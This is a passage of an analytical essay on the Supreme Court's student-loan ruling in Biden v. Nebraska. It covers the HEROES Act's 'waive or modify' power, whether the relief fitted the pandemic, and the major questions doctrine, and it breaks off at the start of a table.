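The argument is easier to follow with a single provision. One of those the Secretary changed appears in the U.S. Code's *Repayment by Secretary of loans of bankrupt, deceased, or disabled borrowers*, which also covers students whose school shuts down. Leaving out some details, the Secretary's two steps change it like this:

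1. **As Congress wrote it:** if a student cannot complete a program because the school closed, the Secretary must discharge everything the borrower owes on the loan.
2. **After the waiver:** the Secretary must discharge everything the borrower owes on the loan.
3. **After the modification:** if the borrower's income was below $125,000 (or $250,000 for a couple), the Secretary must discharge up to $10,000, or up to $20,000 if the borrower ever received a Pell Grant.

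Suppose three single people each owe $15,000 on a Direct Loan from 2015, and none ever received a Pell Grant. The table shows what each would still owe at each stage.

| Borrower | As Congress wrote it | After the waiver | After the modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| School closed, earns $60,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Graduated, earns $60,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Graduated, earns $200,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

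On the government's account, both steps are lawful. The waiver removes a requirement, as waivers do. Alone, it would cancel every borrower's entire debt, which nobody in the administration wanted, so the modification takes back most of that relief. If the Secretary may lawfully cancel as much as the middle column of figures shows, it would be strange if cancelling less broke the law.

The majority answers that the Secretary could not rely on the middle column. The words "because the school closed" identify who gets a benefit rather than imposing a burden on anybody, and deleting them gives the benefit to tens of millions of people whom Congress left out. The next step adds an income ceiling, a dollar cap and a rule about Pell Grants, none of which has a counterpart in the original provision or anything to do with schools closing.

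This answer is mostly convincing, though the line between burdens and benefits is less clear than it looks. The majority's own example of a proper waiver is dropping the written request for a leave of absence, but that request is also a condition for getting a benefit. The difference seems to be how much of the rule survives. A student excused from the written request still gets a leave of absence, but a closed-school discharge that no longer requires a closed school is a different kind of relief.

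The first row of the table also supports the majority. Read literally, the new text would leave the student in the closed-school case $5,000 worse off. The Department surely meant to keep the old discharge and add the new one beside it. If so, it had not changed the closed-school rule, but had used it as a place to attach a separate program. This makes the comparison with the French Revolution a little unfair, because the old rule survived, but it supports Roberts's point that the program was new.

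The same section of the U.S. Code also covers borrowers who become permanently and totally disabled. Their loans are discharged too, but the Secretary can reinstate a loan if, for example, the borrower later earns more than the poverty line. In March 2021 the Department waived some of the administrative requirements for these borrowers so that their loans would not be reinstated. That looks like a waiver on either side's reading. It removed paperwork without replacing it, and it also kept the debts canceled.

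A small modification could also cancel principal. A borrower can qualify for the disability discharge if a condition has kept them from working for at least 60 months. If the Secretary cut this to 48 months for soldiers wounded in a war, some of them would have their whole balance discharged. Yet the change seems moderate even by Scalia's standard, because it would alter only one number in the rule. If it is moderate, the majority's reading limits how much the Secretary can rewrite but still allows some cancellation of principal.

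### The gap between everything and a little

The government's best argument was that a narrow reading of "modify" makes little sense alongside "waive". "Waive" lets the Secretary remove a legal obligation completely. If "modify" allows only small changes, the Secretary can remove an obligation or trim it slightly, but cannot cut it in half. The Office of Legal Counsel called this "a peculiar choice", and Lisa Brown called the interpretation "illogical".

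The Office of Legal Counsel read "waive" and "modify" in light of each other. It accepted that "modify" sometimes means only limited changes, as it did in *MCI*. But the Court in *MCI* relied on context, and in the HEROES Act the word appears beside a power to remove obligations entirely. The office therefore concluded that "modify" should cover any reduction short of a full waiver. It added that lawyers sometimes use the word for big changes. President Wilson, for example, described the power to modify a treaty as the power of "adding or striking out provisions".

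Justice Kagan made much the same argument in dissent. The *Harkenrider intervenors letter re Nebraska v. Biden*, which litigants in another case sent to the court hearing it, quotes her as writing that "modify" "does not stand alone". The litigants inferred that all nine justices would read the word narrowly if it stood alone. That inference goes a little too far, because Kagan was explaining why *MCI* did not control the case, and a judge can do this without agreeing that *MCI* was right.

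Kagan objected mainly to the majority's method. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, she accused the majority of picking "the statute apart piece by piece". The majority found that the plan was too big to count as "modify", and that it didn't count as "waive" because it added new terms. When the government replied that "modify" supplied the new terms, the majority went back to its narrow definition of that word. Kagan thought the phrase, read as a whole, showed that Congress had given the Secretary one broad power to provide relief in emergencies that nobody could foresee.

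The gap between removing an obligation for everyone forever and adjusting it slightly is real but smaller than the government suggested, because the Secretary can also waive a rule for only some people or for only a few months. The Department has done both since 2003. On the majority's reading, the Secretary cannot write a substantially new rule. It isn't strange for an official to have a broad power to excuse people from rules and only a narrow power to write them. For example, a university might let a dean excuse any student from any exam without letting the dean redesign the degree.

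This reply creates a problem for the majority, however. If waivers can be partial, the Secretary could perhaps have waived the duty to repay only for lower-income borrowers, and only for the first $10,000. That would have given nearly the same relief with much less new text. A more flexible reading of "waive" makes the gap look less peculiar, but it also makes the case seem to depend more on which provisions the Department happened to list in its notice.

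### What the surrounding clauses add

The government also relied on the HEROES Act's requirement that the Secretary publish "the terms and conditions to be applied in lieu of" the provisions he waives or modifies. Prelogar argued that Congress must therefore have expected relief to come with new conditions, such as an income limit. This is probably the best phrase in the Act for the government, because "in lieu of" means "instead of", and new terms must be written before they can be applied instead of a rule.

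But the phrase appears in the Act's notice provision, which requires the Secretary to publish any new terms and leaves open how far those terms may go. The majority had already accepted that the Secretary could write some replacement text. The Volokh Conspiracy post argued that if "terms" were itself a source of power, the Secretary could make "virtually any changes" to the loan programs. The phrase fits both readings, though a Congress that expected only minor changes could have chosen narrower wording.

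The Office of Legal Counsel correctly used the "notwithstanding" clause at the start of the Act to show that no other law implicitly limits the power to waive or modify. But the clause only helps once there is a valid waiver or modification. If a statute let a mayor "repair any building notwithstanding any other law", the mayor could ignore zoning rules while fixing a roof, but could not use that power to build a stadium.

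The word "any" has a similar limit. It lets the Secretary waive or modify every provision that applies to the Title IV programs, but it doesn't determine how much he can change them. *MCI* supports this reading, because the statute there let the FCC modify "any requirement" and the FCC still lost.

### The January 2021 memorandum and the answers to it

Reed Rubinstein, an Education Department lawyer, anticipated parts of the majority's argument in the memorandum he wrote for the department against mass cancellation, *Student Loan Principal Balance Cancellation, Compromise, Discharge, and Forgiveness Authority*. The memorandum is mostly about the Secretary's ordinary powers under the Higher Education Act. It covers the HEROES Act in about two pages, much of which is quotation. The Office of Legal Counsel answered him point by point in 2022.

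| Rubinstein's argument | The Office of Legal Counsel's answer |
|---|---|
| "Modify" means to change moderately, as in *MCI*. | He ignored "waive". Together the verbs allow a reduction of any size. |
| The Act refers to avoiding "defaults" and to the "return" of funds, so Congress expected borrowers to repay. | Avoiding defaults is one permitted aim among several, and the "return" clause is about overpayments. Neither requires that a balance remain. |
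| Congress listed specific grounds for canceling loans, and specific provisions prevail over general ones. | The "notwithstanding" clause rules out this inference. The HEROES Act is also quite specific, since it applies only in emergencies. |
| Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not grant huge powers in obscure clauses. | The power to waive any provision in an emergency is neither obscure nor minor. |
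| Mass cancellation risks spending money without an appropriation and letting officials dispense with the law. | No money leaves the Treasury when the government gives up a debt, and Congress authorized waivers in the text. |

The Office of Legal Counsel has the better of the exchange about "defaults" and "return". A law that lets an official help people avoid default does not imply that they must always owe something. It also has a good answer on specific and general provisions, because the whole point of an emergency waiver is to depart from rules that Congress wrote for normal times. (The point about elephants belongs with the major questions doctrine, which comes up later.)

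Both sides' readings of "waive" and "modify" left something out. Rubinstein wrote that "modifying or waiving" repayment amounts would hardly be a moderate change, so he tested both verbs against a definition that applies only to "modify". The Office of Legal Counsel correctly pointed out that he had skipped "waive", and Roberts avoided the mistake by asking separately whether the plan was a waiver. But the Office had analyzed an easier case, a plan that reduced the duty to repay. The definition of "modify" as "reduce in degree or extent" fits that plan well. It hardly fits the plan the Secretary later published, which enlarged the right to a discharge by adding a new ground to the existing ones.

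To show that cancellation could serve the HEROES Act's purposes, the office imagined a soldier permanently disabled in a military operation and unable to work. Title IV probably covers this soldier already, since it requires the Secretary to discharge the loans of people with a permanent and total disability. The example therefore shows that canceling a debt can be a sensible response to a war, but not that the Secretary needs the HEROES Act to do it.

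A stronger example comes from December 2020, when the Department, under the Trump administration, used the HEROES Act to let some borrowers with Perkins and FFEL loans have their "borrower defense" claims judged by more generous standards. A borrower defense is a claim that the borrower should not have to repay, for instance because the school made serious misrepresentations. A successful claim can end the whole debt, so the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the change would almost certainly reduce the principal that borrowers repaid. A month later, Rubinstein correctly wrote that the Department had never used the Act for "blanket or mass" cancellation, but it had already used the Act to adjust an existing ground for relief in a way that would probably cancel some principal. The majority's reading seems to allow this kind of adjustment.

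### The same argument with the cost removed

We can test Roberts's claim that the text was enough by itself by changing the amounts. If the same notice had a cap of $50 instead of $10,000 or $20,000, the plan would cost about $2 billion even if all 40 million eligible borrowers took part, and hardly anyone would call that a matter of vast economic significance. The legal changes would be the same, because the Secretary would still drop the condition about closed schools and add one about income.

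The majority's argument about "waive" passes this test, because adding a new benefit is not a waiver whether the benefit is $50 or $10,000. The argument about combining "waive" and "modify" also passes, as long as one agrees that the replacement text must be modest.

The argument about "modify" is weaker. Many people would say that a $50 credit changes the loan programs "moderately or in minor fashion", which suggests that the amount of money affects how we understand the word. Roberts could fairly reply that the answer depends on the legal change, and that a new ground for discharge is new whatever the amount. But *MCI* does not fully support that reply. Scalia asked how central the filing rule was and what share of customers the change affected, so importance was already part of his definition. Liu and Stiff note that in *West Virginia v. EPA* the Court listed *MCI* as an example of the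 major questions doctrine. That makes it hard to treat *MCI* as authority only on the meaning of a common verb.

In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Bernadette Meyler on SCOTUS' Student Loan Forgiveness Decision*, Meyler, a law professor, criticizes the majority's line between permissible and impermissible modifications as "formalistic". This fits the majority's argument about waivers, which depends on the form the relief took. Its reading of "modify" has nearly the opposite problem, because "moderate" is a matter of degree and the majority gave no way to measure it beyond comparison with what the Department had done before.

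The payment pause, by contrast, was very expensive but had a simple legal form. The Office of Legal Counsel asked why the Act would let the Secretary waive interest and monthly payments but not principal. Under the majority's reading, the answer may be that the pause temporarily lifted requirements and mostly put nothing in their place. The exception is the credit toward loan forgiveness for each skipped month, an added benefit that would eventually cancel principal for some borrowers. If adding benefits disqualifies a waiver, this credit would have to count as a modest modification, even though the pause applied to most people with federal loans.

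The text is therefore enough to invalidate the notice the Secretary published, mainly because he built a new discharge program out of provisions about something else. It is much less clear that the text would have invalidated a notice that waived the first $10,000 of the duty to repay and named the regulations imposing that duty. To strike down such a plan, the majority would have had to rely more on other grounds, such as the major questions doctrine or the Act's requirement that relief be necessary to keep borrowers from ending up worse off because of the emergency.

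## Whether the relief fitted the emergency

Even if "waive or modify" had covered the cancellation of principal, the Secretary of Education would still have needed a reason, arising from the pandemic, to cancel these particular debts. The two sides argued at length about whether he had one, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling that question.

### The Act's three conditions

When it approved the plan, the Office of Legal Counsel found three conditions in the HEROES Act:

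1. The borrower must be an "affected individual".
2. The harm must arise because of the emergency.
3. The Secretary must deem the relief "necessary" to ensure that the borrower does not end up in a worse position financially in relation to the loan.

The nationwide disaster declarations made almost every borrower "affected", and Liu and Stiff report that both sides seemed to accept this for anyone living in the United States. The challengers objected only that the Secretary had made no finding of hardship for borrowers overseas. The Pacific Legal Foundation argued that the plan should have covered only people who had suffered "direct economic hardship", but the Act also lets people qualify in other ways.

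The condition about causes is stricter. The Office of Legal Counsel read "because of" as requiring but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the pandemic. It also concluded that relief should put borrowers back where they would have been without the emergency, but only with respect to their student loans. If a waiter lost $20,000 in wages when restaurants closed, the Secretary could not use the Act to replace the wages, but could offset the loss's effect on the waiter's ability to repay the loan.

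The lawyers disagreed most about "necessary". The word can mean "essential", but the Office of Legal Counsel read it as "appropriate". It pointed out that the Secretary only has to "deem" relief necessary, that to "ensure" something is to make certain of it, and that the Act lets the Secretary act by category instead of case by case. Any category will include some people who don't need help. The Department had also treated "necessary" as meaning "appropriate" since its first waivers in 2003. Democracy Forward's *Amicus Brief by Legal Scholars in Support of Student Debt Relief* (2023) similarly argued that the Secretary had "reasonably concluded" that relief was necessary.

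The Act's list of purposes uses "necessary" without "deems," and the Pacific Legal Foundation took this as a sign that Congress meant "necessary" as a real limit there. The difference may matter less than either side suggested, because the looser reading gives the Secretary leeway over how to prevent a worse position but does not remove the requirement that there be one to prevent.

### The evidence on default

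The Department based its case on what it expected to happen when the payment pause ended. On the day of the announcement, its under secretary, James Kvaal (2022), set out the evidence in a memorandum to Secretary Cardona, *Pandemic-Connected Loan Cancellation*.

The Department first looked at borrowers it had allowed to pause payments after three hurricanes and the northern California wildfires hit them in 2017. In the calendar year before the disasters, 0.3% of them defaulted, which happens when a payment is 270 days late. In the calendar year after their pauses ended, 6.5% defaulted.

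Kvaal also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey of people who had been making loan payments in 2019. Respondents reported how they had managed then and how they expected to manage after the pause.

| Income | Made full payments only occasionally or never in 2019 | Expected difficulty making full payments after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 26% | 51% |
| $40,000 to $75,000 | 18% | 36% |
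| $75,000 to $125,000 | 18% | 24% |

Lower-income student borrowers were also further behind on their other debts in February 2022 than in March 2020, even though most had no student loan payments to make. The pause had saved the average borrower in repayment about $233 a month. The Department estimated that cancellation would cut vulnerable borrowers' monthly payments by $200 to $300, so for them it would have roughly continued the relief from the pause.

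This is decent evidence that many borrowers would struggle, but weaker evidence of how much the pandemic would be the cause. The 0.3% figure is probably too low a baseline, because the sample consisted of people whose payments the Department had suspended, which would have excluded most borrowers already in default. The survey compared people's memories with their forecasts. The six states argued that the risk of default also came from conditions that predated the pandemic, and Kvaal himself attributed part of the recent inflation to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

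The government had a fair answer, though. It had paused payments because of the pandemic, so without the pandemic there would have been no surge in defaults when payments restarted. That seems to satisfy but-for causation, at least for the surge. It also means the harm came partly from the earlier relief. A gradual return to full payments would have fitted that problem better than cancellation, as the law professor Jed Shugerman argued in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), an article about the ruling.

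### A broad cut-off and a fading pandemic

The Secretary maintained that borrowers needed "across-the-board relief", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *With Its Student Loan Decision, the Court Again Limits Agency Authority* (2023). The plan limited relief mainly by income. According to Liu and Stiff, the Department chose $125,000 because borrowers' ability to repay seemed to change at about that level. Nearly 20% of those earning between $100,000 and $124,000 expected difficulty, compared with 14% of those earning more than $125,000. The analysis did not expressly tie its figures to household income, although the plan also set a household limit of $250,000.

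These figures show who has trouble repaying loans, not whom the pandemic hurt. The same is true of the evidence for the extra $10,000 for Pell Grant recipients. The Department found that recipients were about twice as likely to have defaulted as other borrowers with similar incomes, but it measured defaults six to ten years after repayment began, so much of the gap must have existed before 2020.

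Some people did well in the pandemic. Shugerman mentions workers in pharmaceuticals, information technology and grocery delivery. The Pacific Legal Foundation pointed out that someone whose income rose every year from 2019 to 2021 could still qualify for relief. Shugerman thinks the Department could simply have asked for one tax return from before the pandemic and compared incomes. Kvaal proposed that borrowers attest to their incomes, with checks on a sample, so also asking whether their income had fallen would have added little work. That question would have missed people whose pay held steady while their rent went up, but it would have linked eligibility to the pandemic.

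The foundation also objected that people who had paid off their loans could get a refund, which would revive the debt so that the Department could cancel it. These people seem to have been at no risk of default, because they no longer owed anything.

The states could also object to the amount of relief. Borrowers whose whole balance was canceled would have had no risk of default, and they had some before the pandemic, so the states could say that the plan put many borrowers in a "far better position". The government could reply that nobody knew in advance who would default, so it had to help others too to be sure of protecting those who would. That justifies some excess relief, but about three quarters of borrowers in the survey's top income band did not expect any difficulty.

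The government argued that relief could come after the emergency had ended, because the Act requires only that it be "in connection with" an emergency. This must be right in general, since a soldier's injuries can outlast the war. President Biden's statement on television that "the pandemic is over", made in September 2022 between the announcement and the formal notice, is therefore a weaker objection than it sounds. The late date still matters because, as Shugerman notes, nothing by then was so urgent that the Department had to skip the question of who had been harmed.

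### The claim that the pandemic was a pretext

The states also argued that the pandemic was a pretext. Federal agencies must give genuine reasons for their decisions, and a court can set a decision aside if it finds the stated reason contrived. The states said the President's real aim was to keep a campaign promise that Congress had declined to carry out. They added that the administration had elsewhere described the problems with student loans as decades old.

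As further evidence, Shugerman noted that Biden mentioned COVID only once in his speech about the plan. He also noted that the Higher Education Act arguably offered a better legal basis for broad cancellation but required a much slower process, and that the Department published its notice less than a month before the midterm elections.

Some of the history fits this argument less well. Biden promised cancellation before he took office, but apparently not before the emergency. Shugerman found no public endorsement of cancellation by Biden until March 13, 2020, the day President Trump declared the national emergency, though several of Biden's rivals had campaigned on it well before the pandemic. Shugerman also describes the argument about restarting payments as a late addition, but Kvaal made it on the day of the announcement, and the government filed his memorandum in court five days before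 it published the notice.

The leading precedent on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Department said that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that the Secretary of Commerce had decided to seek the question about a week into his tenure, and that his department then looked for another agency to request it. Liu and Stiff, writing before the *Nebraska* ruling, thought that the states' evidence of pretext was much weaker. The Court calls pretext a "narrow exception" to its usual practice of not examining officials' motives, and political priorities alone do not trigger it.

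The pretext claim looks like the weakest of the objections, because a politician can want something for years and then meet an emergency that justifies all or part of it. The poor match between the plan's categories and the people the pandemic harmed is a problem whatever the President's motives were.

### What the Court left open

Liu and Stiff had suggested that the Court might accept cancellation in principle but find too weak a link between this plan and the pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, Roberts's majority opinion instead relied on the meaning of "waive" and "modify" and on the major questions doctrine. Because he found that the Secretary lacked the power, Roberts did not need to decide whether relief was "necessary", whether borrowers would have been in a "worse position" without it, or whether the pandemic was a pretext.

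The opinions still touched on the issue. Justice Kagan imagined asking the Congress that passed the Act whether the Secretary could "give borrowers more relief when an emergency has inflicted greater harm", and she couldn't believe it would say no. Roberts answered that the better question was whether the Secretary could cancel $430 billion in loans "as a pandemic winds down to its end". He couldn't believe Congress would say yes to that.

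Kagan's question assumes that the emergency caused the harm and that the relief matched it, while Roberts's implies that the need had mostly passed. We can't infer from either question what Congress would have said about a large cancellation that the evidence fully supported.

### Testing emergency action by purpose and fit

Shugerman thinks the Court reached the right result for partly the wrong reasons. *The Major Questions Doctrine, Post-Chevron* proposes an "emergency question doctrine" with two steps. When an emergency power is open-ended, judges would first use the statute's context and purpose to determine its scope, without deferring to the executive. They would then ask whether the measure fits the emergency the executive has cited.

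Shugerman finds this approach in *NFIB v. OSHA*, a 2022 pandemic case. The federal workplace safety agency had ordered large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the order, partly because it covered people such as outdoor lifeguards, whose jobs put them at no special risk. The justices accepted that the agency could have regulated laboratories that handle the virus, or unusually cramped workplaces. Shugerman thinks the student debt plan was too broad in the same way, and that a waiver aimed at people the pandemic had harmed would have been easier to defend.

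His reading of the HEROES Act's purpose is less convincing. The Act opens with six findings about military service, and he infers from their references to "active duty" that Congress had "active" emergencies in mind. But "active duty" describes a soldier's job status and has little to do with whether an emergency is at its height. Congress also deliberately extended the Act to all national emergencies. Judges looking for a statute's purpose can emphasize either the findings about soldiers or the wider wording of the power, and they may pick whichever supports the result they prefer. The second step, about fit, involves less guesswork because the Act itself requires a causal link.

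At oral argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh brought up Shugerman's brief and asked how the Court should treat claims of emergency power, given that deferring to them had led to some of its worst mistakes. By Shugerman's account, the Solicitor General did not answer directly, and no justice addressed the question in an opinion.

The majority's method spares judges from weighing survey data or predicting defaults. They can compare the old rule with the new one and ask how much has changed. But the answer doesn't depend on how bad the emergency is. Even if a disaster had wiped out every borrower's income, "modify" would still mean a modest change. Shugerman objects that this would hamper future administrations in real crises.

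Kagan's dissent starts from that problem. Congress could not know in 2003 what the next emergency would do to borrowers, so on her reading it described the goal and left the means open. The Congressional Research Service summarizes her as arguing that a narrow reading of the verbs would work against Congress's aim in passing the Act. *Biden v. Nebraska & Department of Education v. Brown*, from the Constitutional Accountability Center, describes a similar argument in the Center's brief for former Representative George Miller.

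The 2003 debate gives her some support. Representative McKeon, who later joined the brief against the plan, said the bill would let the Secretary act quickly in a situation nobody had considered. Other members, including John Boehner, spoke only of deferring payments. The Office of Legal Counsel suggested that they hadn't thought about cancellation. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they would have approved of cancellation.

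On Kagan's reading, the real limits on the Secretary are the three conditions, so their strength depends on how firmly courts enforce them. If courts let "necessary" mean whatever the Secretary considers appropriate, and accept loose categories, a nationwide emergency removes most of the limits. Shugerman makes roughly this objection when he writes that the dissenters would allow future abuses.

### A disabled soldier and a prosperous lawyer

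Two imaginary borrowers show where the approaches differ. One is a soldier who can't work because of a war but narrowly misses the existing test for a disability discharge. The Secretary uses the HEROES Act to cancel her loan. The other is a single lawyer who earned $80,000 in 2019, $100,000 in 2020 and $200,000 in 2021. He kept his job and saved money while his loan payments were on hold. The 2022 plan would still have cancelled $10,000 of his debt, because borrowers qualified if their income was below the limit in either 2020 or 2021.

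| Approach | Soldier | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Depends on how the Secretary changes the rules | No, because the plan was a new program |
| Shugerman | Yes | No, because the pandemic did him no harm |
| Kagan | Yes | Probably yes, as part of a reasonable category |

The majority's method works badly for the soldier. Slightly relaxing the existing disability test would probably pass as a modest modification, but a separate discharge for wounded soldiers might be a forbidden new program, even though her need is the same either way and Congress had people like her in mind. The method leads to a sensible result for the lawyer, but it would lead to the same result for his neighbor who lost her job in 2020 and never caught up.

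Kagan's approach has the opposite problem. It clearly helps the soldier but makes the lawyer hard to exclude, because a court would have to find the category too loose even though the Act allows relief without case-by-case decisions.

Shugerman's test gives the right result for both borrowers, but it could be too strict. The lawyer also benefited from the payment pause, and the Office of Legal Counsel conceded that some people had not needed it. In March 2023 the lender SoFi sued to end the pause, partly because it covered every federal borrower, not just those still in hardship. A court that required a close fit might have had to agree with SoFi, and might have blocked the pause in March 2020, when nobody could yet tell who would lose their income.

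The cases on pandemic limits on worship suggest a way around this. Shugerman points out that courts deferred to the limits while the danger was uncertain, then demanded closer tailoring as they came to understand the risks. By the same reasoning, the Secretary could pause everyone's payments in the first weeks of an emergency, but would have to sort borrowers better before permanently canceling debts two and a half years later.

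## How economic and political stakes made the question "major"

After interpreting "waive" and "modify", Roberts concluded that the Secretary was claiming power over a major question and so needed clear authorization from Congress. He never decided whether the relief was suited to the pandemic. The Court has no formula for telling when a question is major, so it looks for markers. Roberts relied mainly on the plan's cost, the political fight over it and the Department's past practice.

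### Half a trillion dollars

Roberts put the economic impact at between $469 billion and $519 billion. *The Biden Student Loan Forgiveness Plan* (Smetters, 2022) had given the same range two days after Cardona's announcement, using a budget model from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The lower figure covers people who had left college and whose payments were no longer deferred. The higher figure adds current students and those who would enroll over the following decade. But the Department limited the plan to loans disbursed by June 30, 2022, which excluded those future students, so the higher figure is too high for the plan the Court was judging.

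The Court compared this with a $50 billion figure from its 2021 pandemic case, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had barred landlords from evicting many tenants, relying on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The two sides disputed what the eviction ban cost landlords, and the justices instead used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in emergency rental aid as "a reasonable proxy".

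When Roberts wrote that the loan plan had ten times the impact, he was comparing a forecast of the government's costs with a stand-in for landlords' losses. The comparison is rough, but better figures would not have helped the Secretary, because even the Department's own estimate of $379 billion is more than seven times the benchmark.

Roberts also wrote that the cost came to nearly a third of the government's $1.7 trillion in annual discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. The Heritage Foundation's *In Student Loan Decision, Supreme Court Affirms President’s Power Has Limits* (2023), a commentary from a conservative think tank, quotes this line with approval. The fraction is accurate only near the top of the range of cost estimates. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $400 billion would be about 24%. The comparison also sets a one-time cost against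 a yearly budget.

### Eighty bills and a national debate

As evidence that the question was politically significant, Roberts pointed to the more than 80 student loan forgiveness bills that Congress had considered. None of them passed, according to Capozzi, who analyzed the ruling while in private practice and later represented Missouri against another student loan plan. Roberts noted that members had also proposed resolutions urging the President to cancel debt on his own authority, but these never reached a floor vote. He also cited a speech by Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, as a sign that Congress would not grant the power.

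Some of the proposals resembled the 2022 plan. Liu and Stiff describe a 2020 pandemic bill, also called the Heroes Act, that would have canceled up to $10,000 for "economically distressed borrowers". The House passed a version of the bill, but the debt cancellation provision never became law. Two years later the administration offered at least as much to nearly everyone under an income limit.

Failed bills are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2003. A member may oppose a bill because it is bad policy, or ignore it because the Secretary already seems to have the power. The bills are better evidence that the administration was bypassing the Congress in office at the time. Still, it is odd to treat them as a marker of a major question, because members who repeatedly introduced bills to help borrowers then supplied part of the evidence against helping them.

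Roberts made a second argument, which Capozzi calls "somewhat novel". He contrasted the bitter debate over the plan with the near-unanimous vote for the HEROES Act, and inferred that the members of Congress in 2003 could not have thought they were approving anything so divisive. That is a reasonable inference about what they expected, but it doesn't prove that they meant the power to be narrow. Legislators often agree easily on emergency powers because nobody yet knows who will benefit or what using them will cost.

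### Benefits, burdens and expertise

The Solicitor General argued that the major questions doctrine did not apply because it protects people from heavy regulation, and a program of benefits does not intrude on their lives in that way. Roberts answered that the Court had never drawn such a line, because control of public money is among Congress's most important powers.

He had precedent on his side. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), a case about tax credits for health insurance, the Court had treated "billions of dollars" as a sign of economic significance, and a tax credit is a benefit. An exception would also have had a strange effect alongside the rules on standing. Since few people can sue over a giveaway, the largest ones would have faced both the fewest challengers and the most lenient reading of the law. (A frontier AI halt would restrict companies, so the government's proposed exception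 would not have covered it anyway.)

Agency expertise didn't help the Secretary either. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the justices had doubted that Congress wanted an environmental agency to make energy policy in place of the federal energy regulator. The CDC had a similar problem when it regulated landlords. Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent that the Department of Education, by contrast, was working in its own field, since it runs the student loan programs. Roberts replied that canceling debt on this scale was in the "wheelhouse" of the congressional appropriations committees.

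Capozzi concludes that the doctrine applies even to an agency that knows its subject. This makes the test somewhat lopsided, because lacking expertise counts against an agency but having it helps little. Still, Roberts's answer is sensible, if incomplete. The Department may know better than anyone which borrowers will default, but it can't determine from that whether $400 billion should go to them or to hospitals.

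### Whether the payment pause was a precedent

Roberts wrote that no Secretary had claimed power of this magnitude under the HEROES Act, and that past uses had been "extremely modest and narrow in scope". That is a fair description of the waivers from 2003 to 2019, but not of the payment pause.

By the Department's accounting, the extensions of the pause made in fiscal year 2021 cost $49.5 billion and those made in fiscal year 2022 another $48.6 billion. These figures cover the pause only through the end of 2022, and it continued into 2023. The total almost certainly passed $100 billion, though Liu and Stiff found no public estimate for the whole period. Two administrations had used the Act for relief worth about twice the Court's benchmark.

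The government told the justices that the pause had "permanent and substantial effects", so cancellation was hardly a newly discovered power. It was right about permanence. Borrowers got more time to repay the principal, but they will never owe the interest that the Department waived.

A short time limit and some early support from Congress are not enough to keep a measure from being major. The pause had both, since it was temporary and Congress wrote much the same relief into the CARES Act a week after DeVos announced it. The eviction moratorium had both too. Congress banned many evictions for 120 days in the same law and let the ban expire, and the CDC then issued a broader one. Congress later extended the CDC's ban by a month, which Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, took as a sign that Congress accepted the agency's reading of the law. The majority still called the CDC's claim unprecedented.

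A better way to distinguish the pause from the cancellation is by what the Secretary did. In the pause, the Secretary told borrowers that they did not have to pay for now, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "waive". If the Supreme Court had ruled on the pause, it might well have found the question major and upheld the pause anyway, because the text was clear enough. Capozzi stresses that an agency does not automatically lose once a court finds a major question.

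The pause is therefore weak precedent for erasing loan balances, though it is good precedent for expensive relief. The Congressional Research Service describes the Court's finding as one about the "magnitude or character" of earlier uses. The 2022 plan would have cost roughly four times as much as two years of extensions, a smaller difference in magnitude than "extremely modest" suggests. Roberts was right that the plan was new in character.

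The pause also shows that whether a measure reaches the benchmark can depend on how its costs are added up. The extensions made in fiscal year 2021 cost slightly less than $50 billion in total, as did those made in fiscal year 2022, so no single extension in those years reached the benchmark. An agency that renews a measure every few months could stay below a fixed threshold for years unless courts count the total.

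Past practice is a harder marker to apply to an emergency power than to an ordinary one. The HEROES Act had been in force for 17 years before the pandemic, and in that time no emergency had hit most borrowers at once. The Secretaries may have granted no large relief because they thought their power was small, or just because they had no occasion to use more of it. Capozzi adds that it is unclear where past practice belongs in the analysis. He had expected courts to consider it when asking whether Congress clearly authorized a measure, but Roberts seemed to use it to decide whether the question was major at all. If so, courts will be suspicious of the first big use of almost any emergency law.

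### How much work the stakes did

The majority concluded that the plan failed on the text alone, so the major questions doctrine only confirmed the result. The Heritage Foundation accepts this and says the doctrine appears in "belt-and-suspenders fashion". Capozzi notes that the opinion analyzes the statute's words far more than *West Virginia* did, and that this analysis isn't presented as depending on the doctrine. The Congressional Research Service differs slightly, writing that both the text and the major questions cases "informed" how the Court read the Act.

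Kagan thought the size of the plan had influenced how the majority read the Act. She accused the majority of reading statutes narrowly just when Congress has given agencies broad power to take substantial measures. She also thought the Act satisfied the major questions doctrine, since a power to waive or modify any provision in an emergency clearly authorizes emergency relief.

We can't tell from the vote who is right, because the same six justices accepted both arguments. The 2026 tariff case is more informative. Six justices in that case agreed that the text of IEEPA does not permit tariffs, according to *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

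The statute's text rules out the published notice whatever the plan cost, even with a $50 cap on relief, but it is a much weaker objection to a redrafted notice that directly waived part of the duty to repay. The plan's cost, the failed bills and the lack of earlier cancellations would count just as much against the redraft, so the major questions doctrine would then have decided the case.

This suggests why Roberts included a second argument that he said he did not need. If the Court had ruled on the text alone, the Department could have tried redrafting the notice. Because the Court also required clear authorization for relief on this scale, a redraft looked hopeless, and the administration turned to a different statute within hours. Kagan's charge is therefore too strong for the plan the Court struck down, but it describes fairly well the ruling's effect on plans that could have followed.

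### Amounts below $50 billion

Capozzi reads *Nebraska* to mean that courts should "swiftly conclude" that any measure with an aggregate impact above $50 billion is a major question. He finds nothing in the opinion that makes $50 billion a minimum, so measures with a smaller impact might count too. The table lists the figures he discusses, with the payment pause added for comparison.

| Amount | What it measures | What followed |
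|---|---|---|
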